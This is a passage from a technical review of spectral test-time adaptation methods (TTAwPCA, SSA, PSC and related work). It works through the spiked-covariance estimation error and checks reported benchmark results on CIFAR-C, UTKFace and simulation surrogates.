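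Whichever rule sets the number of components, the method must also handle the directions left out. *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (2026) criticises the method of Adachi and colleagues for leaving the residual subspace unmodelled.

### How badly few samples estimate a direction

Even with the right number of components, PCA may estimate their directions wrongly. The spiked covariance model lets us calculate how large the error is. In its simplest form, the features have variance 1 in every direction except one, where a spike of size λ raises the variance to 1 + λ. When there are hundreds of noise directions, some combination of them will vary a good deal by chance in any one sample, and the estimated direction tilts towards that combination and away from the true direction.

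Let p be the number of dimensions, n the number of samples and γ = p/n. If θ is the angle between the true and estimated leading directions, then as p and n grow in proportion,

cos²θ → (1 − γ/λ²)/(1 + γ/λ) if λ > √γ, and cos²θ → 0 otherwise.

Johnstone and Yang (2018) give this form in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*. Their results parallel earlier ones by Paul (2007) but do not require Gaussian data. The second case falls below a detection threshold, where the spike is too small for the sample and the estimated direction ends up at right angles to the true one.

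Take 768 dimensions, noise variance 1 and a spike of λ = 5. A batch of 64 pictures gives γ = 12, so

cos²θ = (1 − 12/25)/(1 + 12/5) = 0.52/3.4 ≈ 0.153,

and θ is about 67°. With 5,000 pictures, γ = 0.1536, cos²θ ≈ 0.964 and θ is about 11°. At 64 samples, PCA cannot detect a spike below √12 ≈ 3.46 at all.

The estimated variances are wrong too. According to the same theory, the sample variance along the estimated leading direction tends to (1 + λ)(1 + γ/λ), while the true variance along that direction is 1 + λcos²θ. The largest sample variance that noise alone produces tends to (1 + √γ)².

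| Samples | Angle from the true direction | Sample variance along the estimate | Largest sample variance from noise alone | True variance along the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67° | 20.4 | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 24° | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 11° | 6.2 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

With 64 samples, the leading direction appears to have a variance of 20.4, barely more than noise would produce. New images from the same distribution would have a variance of only 1.8 along that direction, so a method that used the first estimate would overstate the variance more than tenfold.

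Johnstone describes the same effect in finance. In a simulation calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange, share returns depended on four common factors. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 shares, PCA could pick out only the largest factor, because the other three fell below the threshold.

Real features don't have equal noise in all other directions, so the angles are only a guide. A stronger spike helps in much the same way as a larger sample. When λ is large, sin²θ is roughly p/(nλ), so doubling either λ or n halves it. In *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, Fan and Wang (2015) develop a theory in which the spike, the sample size and the dimension can all grow together.

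### Dividing the work between source data and test data

Source pictures are usually plentiful before deployment, while test pictures arrive in small batches, so it makes sense to estimate the directions from the source and only a few numbers from each batch. Suppose a direction is fixed in advance and the scores along it have variance 6. The mean score of 64 pictures then has a standard error of √(6/64) ≈ 0.31. If the scores are Gaussian, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 18% of the true variance. Neither error depends on the number of feature dimensions, because the batch isn't used to choose the direction. Matching means and variances along 16 fixed directions takes 32 numbers per batch, whereas a full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries.

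This division of work fails if the shift has turned the important directions, because the source directions are then wrong for the new data, however precisely they were estimated. The alternative is to combine batches, which takes 79 batches of 64 pictures to pass 5,000. The method should average the means and covariance matrices, then compute the directions. Averaging the directions can fail because v and −v describe the same direction but cancel when added. The shift also has to stay the same across all the batches. If the traffic camera goes from dusk to night during those 79 batches, the change of light will appear as a leading direction in the pooled covariance.

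Zhang and colleagues pool confident test samples from all classes into one covariance matrix, which they need to invert. With 64 samples in 768 dimensions, at least 705 of the matrix's eigenvalues are zero, so it has no inverse. They therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix, a form of shrinkage that makes every eigenvalue positive. This stabilizes the inversion but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so it cannot correct badly estimated directions.

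Computing an SVD on every batch can also cause numerical trouble. Adachi and colleagues report that RSD, a rival method that does this, was too unstable to produce a score on the house-price data.

An inaccurate basis does not always reduce accuracy. When Luo and colleagues computed their 16 directions from only 30 source pictures, the average squared cosine between that subspace and the one from 50,000 pictures was 0.61, but mean accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed within a point. In the worked example, which has a spike of 5, 30 pictures would fall just short of the detection threshold, so the leading directions of their features probably have larger spikes than that. Using 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy to 49.2%, about six points below the unadapted model.

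## Filtering noisy components

Once a method has a principal basis, the simplest correction is to shrink the components in which noise outweighs signal. Cordier and colleagues built an early test-time method, TTAwPCA, on this idea in 2022. It is now mainly of historical interest because, on average, it hardly improved on batch-statistics adaptation. Its results for individual corruptions are more informative because they show where filtering works and where it fails.

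### How much to shrink a component

Suppose the clean scores along a principal direction have variance λ, and sensor grain adds independent noise of variance s². The observed variance is then λ + s². A filter that multiplies each observed score by a gain g leaves an average squared error of

(1 − g)²λ + g²s².

The first term is lost signal and the second is noise that gets through. Their sum is smallest when

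g = λ/(λ + s²).

The four training pictures had variances of 8 and 2 along the two directions. If s² = 3, the best gains are 0.73 and 0.40, and they reduce the total error from 6 to about 3.4. Dropping the weaker direction and leaving the stronger one unchanged would give a total error of 5.

Filtering this way assumes that the corruption adds variance. If blur instead halves every score along the first direction and adds no noise, the right gain is 2. Leaving the scores unchanged gives an average squared error of 2, and applying the gain of 0.73 that suited the grain raises it to 3.2.

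### The algorithm

TTAwPCA filters the output of the network's first convolutional layer. The first two steps happen before deployment, and the rest repeat for each batch of 200 test images.

1. Run the source pictures through the first layer and flatten each output into one row. In WideResNet-28-10, the network that Cordier and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a row has 16,384 entries (16 channels at 32 by 32 positions).
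2. Centre the rows, compute their SVD, and keep the 2,000 leading directions with their singular values.
3. Project the centred test outputs onto those directions, multiply each score by its gain, reconstruct the outputs and pass them to the rest of the network.
4. Compute the entropy of the predictions and take one gradient step on the 2,000 parameters that control the gains.
5. Classify the same batch with the updated filter. In episodic use, reset the parameters before the next batch.

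The network's weights stay fixed, so an operator can switch the filter off without reloading the model. Cordier and colleagues point out that 2,000 parameters is about a ninth of the 17,952 that Tent adjusts in the same network. But the stored basis is far larger, with 2,000 × 16,384 numbers, or about 33 million, which is nearly as many as the network has weights.

They tried two formulas for the gain. Writing σᵢ for the source singular value of component i and γᵢ for its learned parameter, the ReLU filter is

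Fᵢ = σᵢ/(σᵢ + max(γᵢ, 0))

and the exponential filter is

Fᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(γᵢ² − σᵢ)).

For two components with singular values 100 and 1 and a penalty of 10, the ReLU filter gives gains of 100/110 ≈ 0.91 and 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so it keeps most of the strong component and removes most of the weak one. The exponential filter with γ² = 10 cuts off more sharply, with gains of almost exactly 1 and about 0.0001.

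The ReLU formula comes from ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing large coefficients. Ridge regression minimizes

‖y − Xθ‖² + γ‖θ‖².

Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient along each principal direction by σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + γ). This factor is the ideal gain for additive noise of variance s² when γ = ns², where n is the number of examples.

TTAwPCA differs from ridge regression in two ways. It uses σᵢ where ridge regression uses σᵢ², so it shrinks strong components more (in the example, ridge regression would give the first component a gain of 0.999). It also learns a separate penalty for each component, so weaker components don't necessarily shrink more. For example, penalties of 300 and 0 would give the strong component a gain of 0.25 and the weak one a gain of 1.

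The right penalty depends on the noise level. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) derives a similar rule for models that adapt by gradient descent on a few labelled examples. After T steps, the gain on a component with eigenvalue λ is 1 − (1 − ρλ)^T, where ρ is a scaled step size. Under a Gaussian model, the ideal gain is λ/(λ + λ*), where λ* is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. A fixed number of steps therefore cannot suit every noise level. Wakayama's labelled examples provide some evidence about the noise, whereas TTAwPCA has to set its penalties from entropy, which doesn't measure noise.

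### Average results

Cordier and colleagues tested the filters at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C and on CIFAR-100-C, its counterpart with 100 classes. The table gives the average error over the 15 corruptions, in per cent. The first two methods learn nothing, so they have no separate online result.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | CIFAR-100-C, episodic | CIFAR-100-C, online |
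|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.53 | – | 85.54 | – |
| Batch statistics | 20.44 | – | 36.61 | – |
| Tent | 19.96 | 18.57 | 34.56 | 31.70 |
| Exponential filter | 20.35 | 20.28 | 37.89 | 37.89 |
| ReLU filter | 20.42 | 20.45 | 36.62 | 36.83 |

Both filters more than halve the unadapted network's error, but batch statistics alone do too. In episodic use, the ReLU filter's average error is within 0.02 points of that of batch statistics on both datasets, and the two differ by less than half a point on every corruption. Cordier and colleagues say TTAwPCA follows methods that adapt through batch-normalization statistics, so the filtered network probably used them too. If it did, batch statistics account for nearly all of the ReLU filter's improvement.

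The paper has no ablation that separates the effect of the filter from the effect of batch statistics. This would require two runs, one using the filter with the stored normalization statistics and one using batch statistics with the gains fixed at 1. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses batch statistics alone as the control for entropy-based methods on CIFAR-10-C, and a spectral filter needs the same control.

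Tent's episodic average on CIFAR-10-C also appears to be wrong. The 15 errors listed beside it average 20.42%, not 19.96%, which would put Tent level with the ReLU filter and almost level with batch statistics. One gradient step may be too little to make a difference here. Cordier and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, whose first step changes each parameter by about the learning rate, here 0.001. A ReLU filter that starts with no penalty would end the step with penalties of about 0.001 at most, which hardly shrink a component unless its singular value is also tiny.

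### Noise, blur and contrast

The exponential filter's effect varies widely between corruptions, which its average doesn't show. The next table gives the percentage points the filter adds to the episodic error of batch-statistics adaptation, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −2.58 | −1.29 |
| Shot noise | −2.57 | −1.01 |
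| Impulse noise | −2.50 | −1.36 |
| JPEG compression | −2.62 | −2.19 |
| Glass blur | −0.24 | +0.13 |
| Fog | +0.83 | +3.34 |
| Motion blur | +1.07 | +3.75 |
| Zoom blur | +1.63 | +3.39 |
| Reduced contrast | +1.95 | +3.28 |
| Defocus blur | +2.00 | +5.49 |

The five corruptions missing from the table (snow, frost, brightness, elastic distortion and pixelation) all become slightly worse on both datasets.

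Cordier and colleagues attribute the losses to corruptions that shrink the singular values, since a penalty can only weaken the corresponding components further. They also tried giving each gain a multiplier, which might have let the filter amplify weakened components, but found this approach unstable.

Measurements of the pictures support this account. In *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the power of clean and shifted ImageNet pictures at different spatial frequencies, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. Noise raised the power at high frequencies, while blur and reduced contrast lowered it. *Family Matters* (2025) also describes blur as a filter that weakens high frequencies, but describes noise as spreading energy across all frequencies. The leading principal components of photographs tend to be smooth, coarse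 patterns, so shrinking the weaker components smooths the picture. This helps with grain but further damages pictures that are already blurred. The improvement on JPEG pictures would make sense if the filter smooths the false edges that compression creates, but Cordier and colleagues did not test this.

The difference between the corruptions more likely comes from the exponential filter's gains than from discarding all but 2,000 components. The ReLU filter discards the same components and still matches batch statistics almost everywhere.

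### Online use and a hundred classes

Carrying the adapted state from batch to batch lowered Tent's error on both datasets but barely helped the filters. Cordier and colleagues say the filter was too unstable to converge online. They also found that more gradient steps increased the error, which they attribute to entropy minimization having no term that regularizes the distribution of the predictions.

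Their results for the exponential filter suggest another explanation: its gains hardly changed during adaptation. On six of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, its online and episodic errors agree to two decimal places. Cordier and colleagues mention dividing the singular values by the largest one for stability. If they did this in these runs, the exponential filter starts at γ = 0 with gains of 0.73 for the strongest component and about 0.5 for the weakest. It would then smooth every picture a little before any adaptation, which could produce the same pattern of improvements and losses.

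On CIFAR-100-C, the exponential filter did worse than batch statistics alone. Cordier and colleagues suggest that many of the 100 classes are so similar that a small change in the leading components can make the model confuse them. They also see a problem with the choice of layer, because the first may not separate the classes well enough to give reliable components, but later layers mix the corruption with the features needed for the task.

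The assumption about variance can also fail in late layers, even for noise. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) found that the variance of CLIP's image features, both within and between classes, fell as severity rose for all 15 corruptions. They explain this with a simplified model in which a corruption adds the same component to every feature, and CLIP then scales each feature to length 1. The shared component takes up part of that fixed length and leaves less for the differences between images.

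For example, suppose that class differences and background each contribute 4 to a feature's squared length before scaling. After scaling, the variance is 0.5 between classes and 0.5 within them. If a corruption adds a shared component of squared length 10 and random noise of squared length 2, the total squared length becomes 20. The variance between classes falls to 4/20 = 0.2, and the variance within classes falls to 6/20 = 0.3 even though the corruption added noise. The shared component causes most of the drop in between-class variance, but it has no variance itself because it is the same in every picture, so a filter based on inflated variance would miss it.

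### Later spectral filters

Work from 2025 and 2026 still adapts models through spectral components, but most of it no longer filters source principal components with penalties learned from entropy.

*Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shrinkage but sets its strength differently. Each layer represents its input as a combination of a few learned patterns. It subtracts a threshold from the size of each coefficient and sets coefficients smaller than the threshold to zero. After training, the method adjusts the thresholds on 100 unlabelled corrupted images, using a loss that favours stronger shrinkage but penalizes poor reconstruction of the input. The learned shrinkage increased with severity for every type of noise, which matches the calculation for additive noise.

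The gain over batch statistics was small again. On an existing sparse-coding network under Gaussian noise, adapting the shrinkage reached 65.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 64.91% for batch statistics. The margin was between 0.2 and 0.9 points in all seven comparisons across CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Qin and colleagues reported results only for noise corruptions, which suit shrinkage best. Their method can also update the normalization statistics while adapting the shrinkage.

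Other methods do not treat weak or high-frequency components as noise. *Deep Edge Filter* (2025) keeps abrupt changes in deep features and removes the smooth part, which is roughly the opposite of what TTAwPCA does. It raised accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it on source images.

Li, Hu and Duan (2026), in *FIND*, found that no frequency band was safe to remove from LiDAR scans, the clouds of 3D points that self-driving cars use to detect objects. Their basis is the eigenvectors of a graph linking neighbouring points. Removing low frequencies destroyed an object's overall shape, removing middle ones broke it into fragments, and removing high ones erased details such as wheels. *FIND* therefore learns a separate response for each of 12 bands. It starts with higher gains for bands whose energy, relative to its mean, varies less from object to object.

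The filter in FIND selects the points from which the detector makes its own training labels, and the detector adapts along with the filter. On a benchmark of corrupted scans, FIND raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 54.95 to 59.62, compared with 57.48 for the best earlier method. Li and colleagues tested the parts of their loss separately, but every version in that comparison used the filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributes. *3D Test-time Adaptation via Graph Spectral Driven Point Shift* (2025), an earlier paper, also adapts point clouds in a graph basis, using 100 components.

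Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *MixTTA* that corruption changes the correlations between channels, most of all in early layers, which strengthens one argument for filtering there. Tent scales and shifts each channel separately, so it cannot undo this change, but a filter on principal components can because each component combines many channels. However, *MixTTA* uses a small learned matrix, rather than a fixed PCA basis, to mix the channels at each normalization layer. Adding this matrix raised Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.2% to 55.2%.

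*IMSE* (Baek, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to TTAwPCA. It adapts vision transformers by computing the SVD of each linear layer's weight matrix and changing only the singular values. A layer with weights W = UΣVᵀ maps an input x to the sum of the terms σᵢuᵢ(vᵢ·x), so changing σᵢ multiplies the input's coordinate along vᵢ by a gain, as TTAwPCA does. Unlike in TTAwPCA, the directions come from the weights and the gain can exceed 1.

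IMSE also minimizes entropy. Baek and colleagues found that entropy minimization alone often makes the model rely on a few directions that respond to the corruption, so they add a loss that rewards each direction for responding differently to different parts of the input. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, IMSE raised accuracy from 51.0% to 69.0%, while Tent reached 62.8%. Part of IMSE's lead over Tent may come from its sample selection and optimizer, which it takes from SAR, a method that reached 63.6%. On low-contrast images, where the exponential filter had raised the error, IMSE raised accuracy from 31.8% to 67.6%, while Tent reached 62.4%.

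## Matching means and variances inside the source subspace

An ordinary regression network outputs one number, such as a person's age or head angle. It gives no class probabilities, so there is no entropy to minimize, and neither Tent nor the entropy-trained filters can adapt it.

One substitute is to make altered copies of each picture and adapt the network until its predictions for the copies agree. Adachi and colleagues tried this with 32 copies per picture, using a network trained to output digits as numerical values. It was trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After adaptation, the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error were both about 76, although every correct answer lay between 0 and 9. The similarity of the two errors suggests that the network gave nearly the same wildly wrong number for every picture, and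 a constant output satisfies the objective perfectly because the predictions for the copies always agree.

The developer stores the mean and variance of the source features along some principal directions as a fixed reference. The method then adjusts the network until the test features have the same mean and variance along those directions.

### Why regression features occupy few directions

The features of the house-number and age networks occupied only 14 and 76 of 2,048 dimensions. When Adachi and colleagues trained classifiers on the same two datasets, SVHN and UTKFace (a set of face photographs), the features occupied 64 and 1,471 dimensions.

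*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme form of this pattern, called neural regression collapse. When each label has n numbers, the last-layer features come to lie in the space spanned by their first n principal components, and the head's weight vectors lie in the same space. With one output, that space is a line. The paper reports this collapse on six datasets, including UTKFace, but only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

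The explanation uses a simplified model that treats each training feature z as a free variable and penalizes long features and large head weights. The head computes w·z + b, which depends only on the part of z along w. Any part at right angles to w adds to the penalty without changing the prediction, so the optimal solution has none, but without the penalty, training would not remove it.

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found the same pattern in several layers below the last, where the feature covariance also aligned with the label covariance. So in a collapsed regression network, the leading principal directions encode the label, whereas in a classifier they might equally encode something else, such as the time of day. This holds for the training data, but a corruption can still push features in other directions.

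A rank of 14 or 76 is compatible with near-collapse onto one line, because the rank also counts directions with very little variance.

### Significant-Subspace Alignment

Adachi and colleagues presented Significant-Subspace Alignment (SSA) in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its first three steps happen once, before deployment, and the rest repeat for each batch of 64 test inputs.

1. Run the source data through the network and compute the mean and covariance matrix of the last-layer features.
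2. Keep the 100 eigenvectors vₖ with the largest eigenvalues λₖ, and store them with the eigenvalues and the mean.
3. Give each direction the weight αₖ = 1 + |w·vₖ|, where w is the head's weight vector.
4. Compute the features of the test batch, subtract the source mean and project the result onto the stored directions.
5. Compute the mean mₖ and variance sₖ² of the scores along each direction.
6. Compute the loss below and take a gradient step on the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. The head and all other weights stay fixed.

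The loss is

L = ½ Σ αₖ [ (mₖ² + λₖ)/sₖ² + (mₖ² + sₖ²)/λₖ − 2 ].

Before weighting, each direction contributes a symmetric Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here both are Gaussians, one with mean 0 and variance λₖ and the other with mean mₖ and variance sₖ². The contribution is zero only if both the means and the variances match.

Suppose the source variance along a direction is 4, and the test scores have mean 1 and variance 9. The direction contributes

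½ [ (1 + 4)/9 + (1 + 9)/4 − 2 ] ≈ 0.53

before weighting. About 0.18 of this comes from the mean and 0.35 from the variance. If w·v is 0.5, the weight is 1.5 and the contribution rises to 0.79.

The loss depends on ratios, so the scale of a direction doesn't matter. Dividing all the scores by 10 gives a source variance of 0.04, a test mean of 0.1 and a test variance of 0.09, and the loss is again 0.53. Ignoring scale stops the strongest directions from dominating the loss, but it also means that directions with almost no source variance can produce very large losses. If the source variance is 0.0001 and the test variance is 0.01, the loss is 49 even with no change in the mean. If the source variance is exactly zero, the loss is infinite.

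The Gaussian assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the loss uses only means and variances. Adachi and colleagues plotted the scores along a few directions and found that they looked roughly Gaussian, while the raw feature entries were concentrated at zero. They attribute the scores' Gaussian shape to the central limit theorem, since each score adds up many feature entries. The plots support the assumption better than this argument does, because the theorem needs the entries to be close to independent, which is doubtful when feature vectors with 2,048 entries occupy only 14 dimensions.

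### What a perfect match can achieve

In a fully collapsed network with one output, the prediction is a linear function of the score along a single line. If the test scores have the same mean and variance as the source scores, the test predictions also have the same mean and variance as the source predictions. This match is correct only if the test labels have the same mean and variance as the source labels.

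Adachi and colleagues state their assumption as covariate shift, but that alone is not enough. As the school camera example showed, SSA and its successors also assume that the target features would have the source's mean and variance if the unwanted change were absent. For classifiers, *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that matching can lower accuracy when the class proportions change, and that deeper layers are more sensitive to such changes.

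Even if the condition holds, a match doesn't ensure that each picture receives the right number. The usual score for regression is R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average label. A perfect model scores 1, the constant guess scores 0 and anything worse is negative. Suppose predictions and labels have the same mean and the same variance σ², and their correlation is ρ. The mean squared error is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

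R² = 2ρ − 1.

With a correlation of 0.5, perfectly matched predictions are no better than the constant guess. To do better, adaptation must raise the correlation. SSA can do this because it changes the normalization layers throughout the network, which affects different pictures differently.

### Results on four datasets

Adachi and colleagues tested SSA on four shifts. The first was from SVHN to MNIST, and the second applied 13 kinds of corruption to UTKFace at the highest severity. The third used Biwi Kinect, which contains pictures of people with known head angles, and they trained on one sex and tested on the other. The fourth used California Housing, a tabular dataset of house prices and neighbourhood data, with inland areas as the source and coastal areas as the target. The results table gives R². Except in the online column, each method adapted in one pass over the test data and was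 then scored on the same data.

| Shift | No adaptation | Batch statistics | SSA | SSA, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 0.406 | 0.396 | 0.511 | 0.488 |
| UTKFace, corrupted | −0.678 | 0.654 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| Biwi Kinect | 0.706 | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.761 |
| California Housing | 0.605 | 0.318 | 0.639 | – |

(Adachi and colleagues also print 0.020 for the unadapted UTKFace network, but −0.678 is the average of the 13 scores they list.)

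The improvement is by far the largest on UTKFace, where the average error in age fell from 18.6 years to 6.8. Without adaptation, the features of the corrupted faces shrank almost to a single point, so the network could hardly tell the faces apart. However, batch statistics alone reduced the error to 8.2 years. SSA's own contribution on corrupted pictures is therefore closer to 0.08 in R² than to 1.4, its total gain over the unadapted network.

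SSA has a clearer advantage on the two shifts where batch statistics lowered the score. Fine-tuning with target labels reached 0.874 on SVHN to MNIST and 0.729 on California Housing, and SSA closed only about 22% and 27% of the gap to those scores.

Matching may be a poor fit for California Housing, because coastal homes tend to cost more, so the average prediction ought to rise. Consistent with this concern, R² fell from 0.605 without adaptation to 0.496 when SSA matched only the leading direction, and it exceeded 0.605 only when SSA matched more directions. The 0.639 in the table comes from matching ten directions, since the default of 100 doesn't work on this dataset. Nobody has tested whether the price difference caused the drop.

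SSA can also improve networks with several outputs, but it doesn't always improve every output. For one network that predicted all three head angles, SSA raised the average score from 0.760 to 0.793. But when the network was adapted from women to men, the score for yaw (turning the head left or right) fell from 0.628 to 0.555.

SSA can also help when the feature subspace is large. In a vision transformer trained on SVHN, the features occupied 503 of 768 dimensions, and SSA raised R² on MNIST from 0.658 to 0.741. The same loss can adapt classifiers. For a classifier trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 80.0%, compared with 75.7% for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 76.1% and Tent reached 74.0%, and combining the two added less than 0.1 points.

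### Which parts of SSA matter

To test how much the principal directions help, Adachi and colleagues replaced them with the raw feature entries that had the largest variances. They also tried SSA with equal weights on all directions.

| Version | SVHN to MNIST | UTKFace | Biwi Kinect | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature entries | 0.333 | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.626 |
| Principal directions, equal weights | 0.508 | 0.728 | 0.778 | 0.633 |
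| Full SSA | 0.511 | 0.731 | 0.778 | 0.639 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from using the principal directions. Matching raw entries instead gave worse results than the unadapted network on SVHN to MNIST and Biwi Kinect. The head-based weights added at most 0.006, probably because directions with high variance already tend to affect the output strongly.

Matching all the raw entries diverged on SVHN and California Housing, where many entries never vary. On UTKFace and Biwi Kinect it reached 0.705 and 0.753, better than no adaptation but worse than SSA.

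SSA became unstable at 400 directions on SVHN, 1,000 on Biwi Kinect and 50 on California Housing. The default of 100 works on SVHN even though it is well above the rank of 14. The extra directions presumably have tiny variances that the rank count treats as zero. Because the loss is so sensitive to such directions, including some of them penalizes test features that spread into regions that contained no source features. With hundreds of them, this penalty outweighs the rest of the loss.

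The scale-free loss also helps. Adachi and colleagues compared it with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in standard deviations. In the worked example this distance is 2, but it falls to 0.02 when all the scores are ten times smaller, so weak directions add little to the loss. Using this distance with the principal directions gave 0.425 on SVHN to MNIST, 0.628 on UTKFace and 0.738 on Biwi Kinect, all lower than SSA's results. With raw entries, the choice of loss made little difference.

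SSA is sensitive to the size of the batch because a small batch has a different mean and variance from the source by chance. If the scores are Gaussian and nothing has shifted, the expected loss for a batch of B inputs is

2/(B − 3)

per direction, before weighting. This is 0.03 for 64 inputs. For eight inputs it is 0.4, nearly as large as the 0.53 from the real shift in the worked example, so much of the gradient would respond to noise. In the experiments, batches of eight reduced R² on SVHN to MNIST to 0.353, below the unadapted network, while batches of 16 gave 0.497.

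The learning rate matters too. On SVHN to MNIST, values from 0.0005 to 0.005 gave almost the same result as the default of 0.001. At 0.01, the average fell to 0.212, again below the unadapted network, and the results varied widely from run to run.

### Oblique directions and the residual subspace

Principal scores are uncorrelated on the source data, but a shift can make them correlated, and SSA cannot detect this. Suppose two directions have source variances of 8 and 2, and the test scores have the same means and variances but a covariance of 3. SSA's loss is zero. Yet along the diagonal between the two directions, the source variance is (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and the test variance is (8 + 2 + 2 × 3)/2 = 8. Along the other diagonal, the source variance is also 5, but the test variance is 2.

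Predictive Spectral Calibration (PSC), a method from March 2026, includes these diagonals. For every pair of principal directions vᵢ and vⱼ, it also matches the mean and variance along (vᵢ + vⱼ)/√2 and (vᵢ − vⱼ)/√2. With K principal directions, this gives K² directions in total. Half the difference between the two diagonal variances is the covariance, here (8 − 2)/2 = 3, so matching the variances along all K² directions also matches the full covariance matrix inside the subspace. A small batch cannot match that matrix exactly. With 64 inputs, the covariance matrix of the scores has at most 63 non-zero eigenvalues, so it cannot match 100 positive source variances.

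PSC also adds a term for the residual subspace, which SSA ignores apart from any nearly empty directions among the 100 it keeps. PSC treats the residual features as having the same variance in every direction. On the source, this variance is τ, the average of the discarded eigenvalues. If the residual features of the test batch have mean μ and average variance ν per direction, and there are R residual directions, the term is

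½ [ (‖μ‖²/R)(1/τ + 1/ν) + τ/ν + ν/τ − 2 ].

For example, if the mean stays at zero and the residual variance doubles, the term is ½(0.5 + 2 − 2) = 0.25. PSC must leave some variance outside the subspace, because the term is undefined if τ is zero.

*Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* compares PSC with new runs of the older methods. Its unadapted network scores 0.239 on SVHN to MNIST, but Adachi and colleagues' network scored 0.406, so the figures below are comparable only with each other.

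| Method | SVHN to MNIST | UTKFace, average |
|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics | 0.341 | 0.563 |
| SSA | 0.452 | 0.583 |
| PSC without the residual term | 0.473 | 0.604 |
| PSC with the residual term | 0.457 | 0.619 |

Without the residual term, PSC improved on SSA by 0.021 on both datasets. The oblique directions may not explain all of this improvement, since PSC also has a more flexible formula for the weights.

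The residual term raised the score on corrupted faces from 0.604 to 0.619 but lowered it on SVHN to MNIST from 0.473 to 0.457. *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* argues that corruption adds noise outside the source subspace but leaves the picture's content the same, so suppressing that noise helps. Moving from photographed house numbers to handwriting changes the pictures in many more ways, and forcing the residual features to resemble the source limits how much the network can adjust.

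This account of when the assumption about the residual subspace holds is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one dataset of each kind and differences of about 0.015, with no measure of variation between runs. In Adachi and colleagues' experiments, SSA's score on SVHN to MNIST varied by about 0.03 between runs. A developer without target labels would also have to rely on what they know about the cause of the shift to decide whether to use the term.

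### A bound on the average prediction

PSC comes with a guarantee that limits how far the average prediction can drift. It assumes that the features inside the subspace and the residual features are independent Gaussians, with equal variance in every residual direction. Let D be the symmetric KL divergence between the source and target feature distributions under this model, and let σ be the standard deviation of the predictions on the source. The bound is then

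|average target prediction − average source prediction| ≤ σ√(2D).

If the average feature moves by μ, the average prediction moves by w·μ. Let x be the length of μ after dividing each coordinate by the source standard deviation in that direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·μ| is at most σx. The divergence D equals x²/2 plus terms that are never negative, so x is at most √(2D), and the average prediction moves by at most σ√(2D).

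In the worked example with a source variance of 4 and a test mean of 1, the average prediction drifts by half a standard deviation. The bound allows a drift of √(2 × 0.53) ≈ 1.03 standard deviations, about twice as much.

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a small D, because PSC divides the residual part of the divergence by the number of residual directions. With 2,048 feature entries and 100 principal directions, there are 1,948 residual directions, so a residual loss of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence of about 19.5. At that divergence, the bound allows the average prediction to drift by more than six standard deviations.

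The bound also applies to the average prediction, not to the error. Even when the means and variances match exactly, every prediction can be wrong, as in the example of the 180° turn. If the labels really have changed, the average prediction should change with them, so a small drift is itself a mistake.

### Simulation surrogates

Engineers sometimes replace a slow physical simulation with a neural surrogate, a network trained to approximate its results. The input may be a few numbers, such as the thickness of a metal sheet, and the output may be the stress at up to a million points. In *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics*, Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues (2026) tested SSA on four simulation tasks, with test inputs outside the range of the training data. They also introduced a more conservative method, SATTS. The table gives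 the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. For the last column, they used the target labels to choose the best adapted model.

| Task | No adaptation | SSA | SATTS | Chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Electric motor | 0.109 | 0.336 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Sheet-metal forming | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.157 | 0.156 |
| Heatsink | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.732 |

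SSA tripled the error on the motor task and raised it by a third on metal forming. It made almost no difference on the other two tasks. Tent did worse than SSA on all four, even though Zimmel and colleagues used it with a network that predicts a variance as well as a mean, so that there was some uncertainty to minimize.

Zimmel and colleagues attribute the instability to uninformative feature directions, which make the statistics unreliable when the output is very large. The kind of shift may also contribute. Grain on a photograph is unwanted, but a thicker metal sheet deforms differently, so the features that represent thickness should change. Matching them to the source removes information that the network needs.

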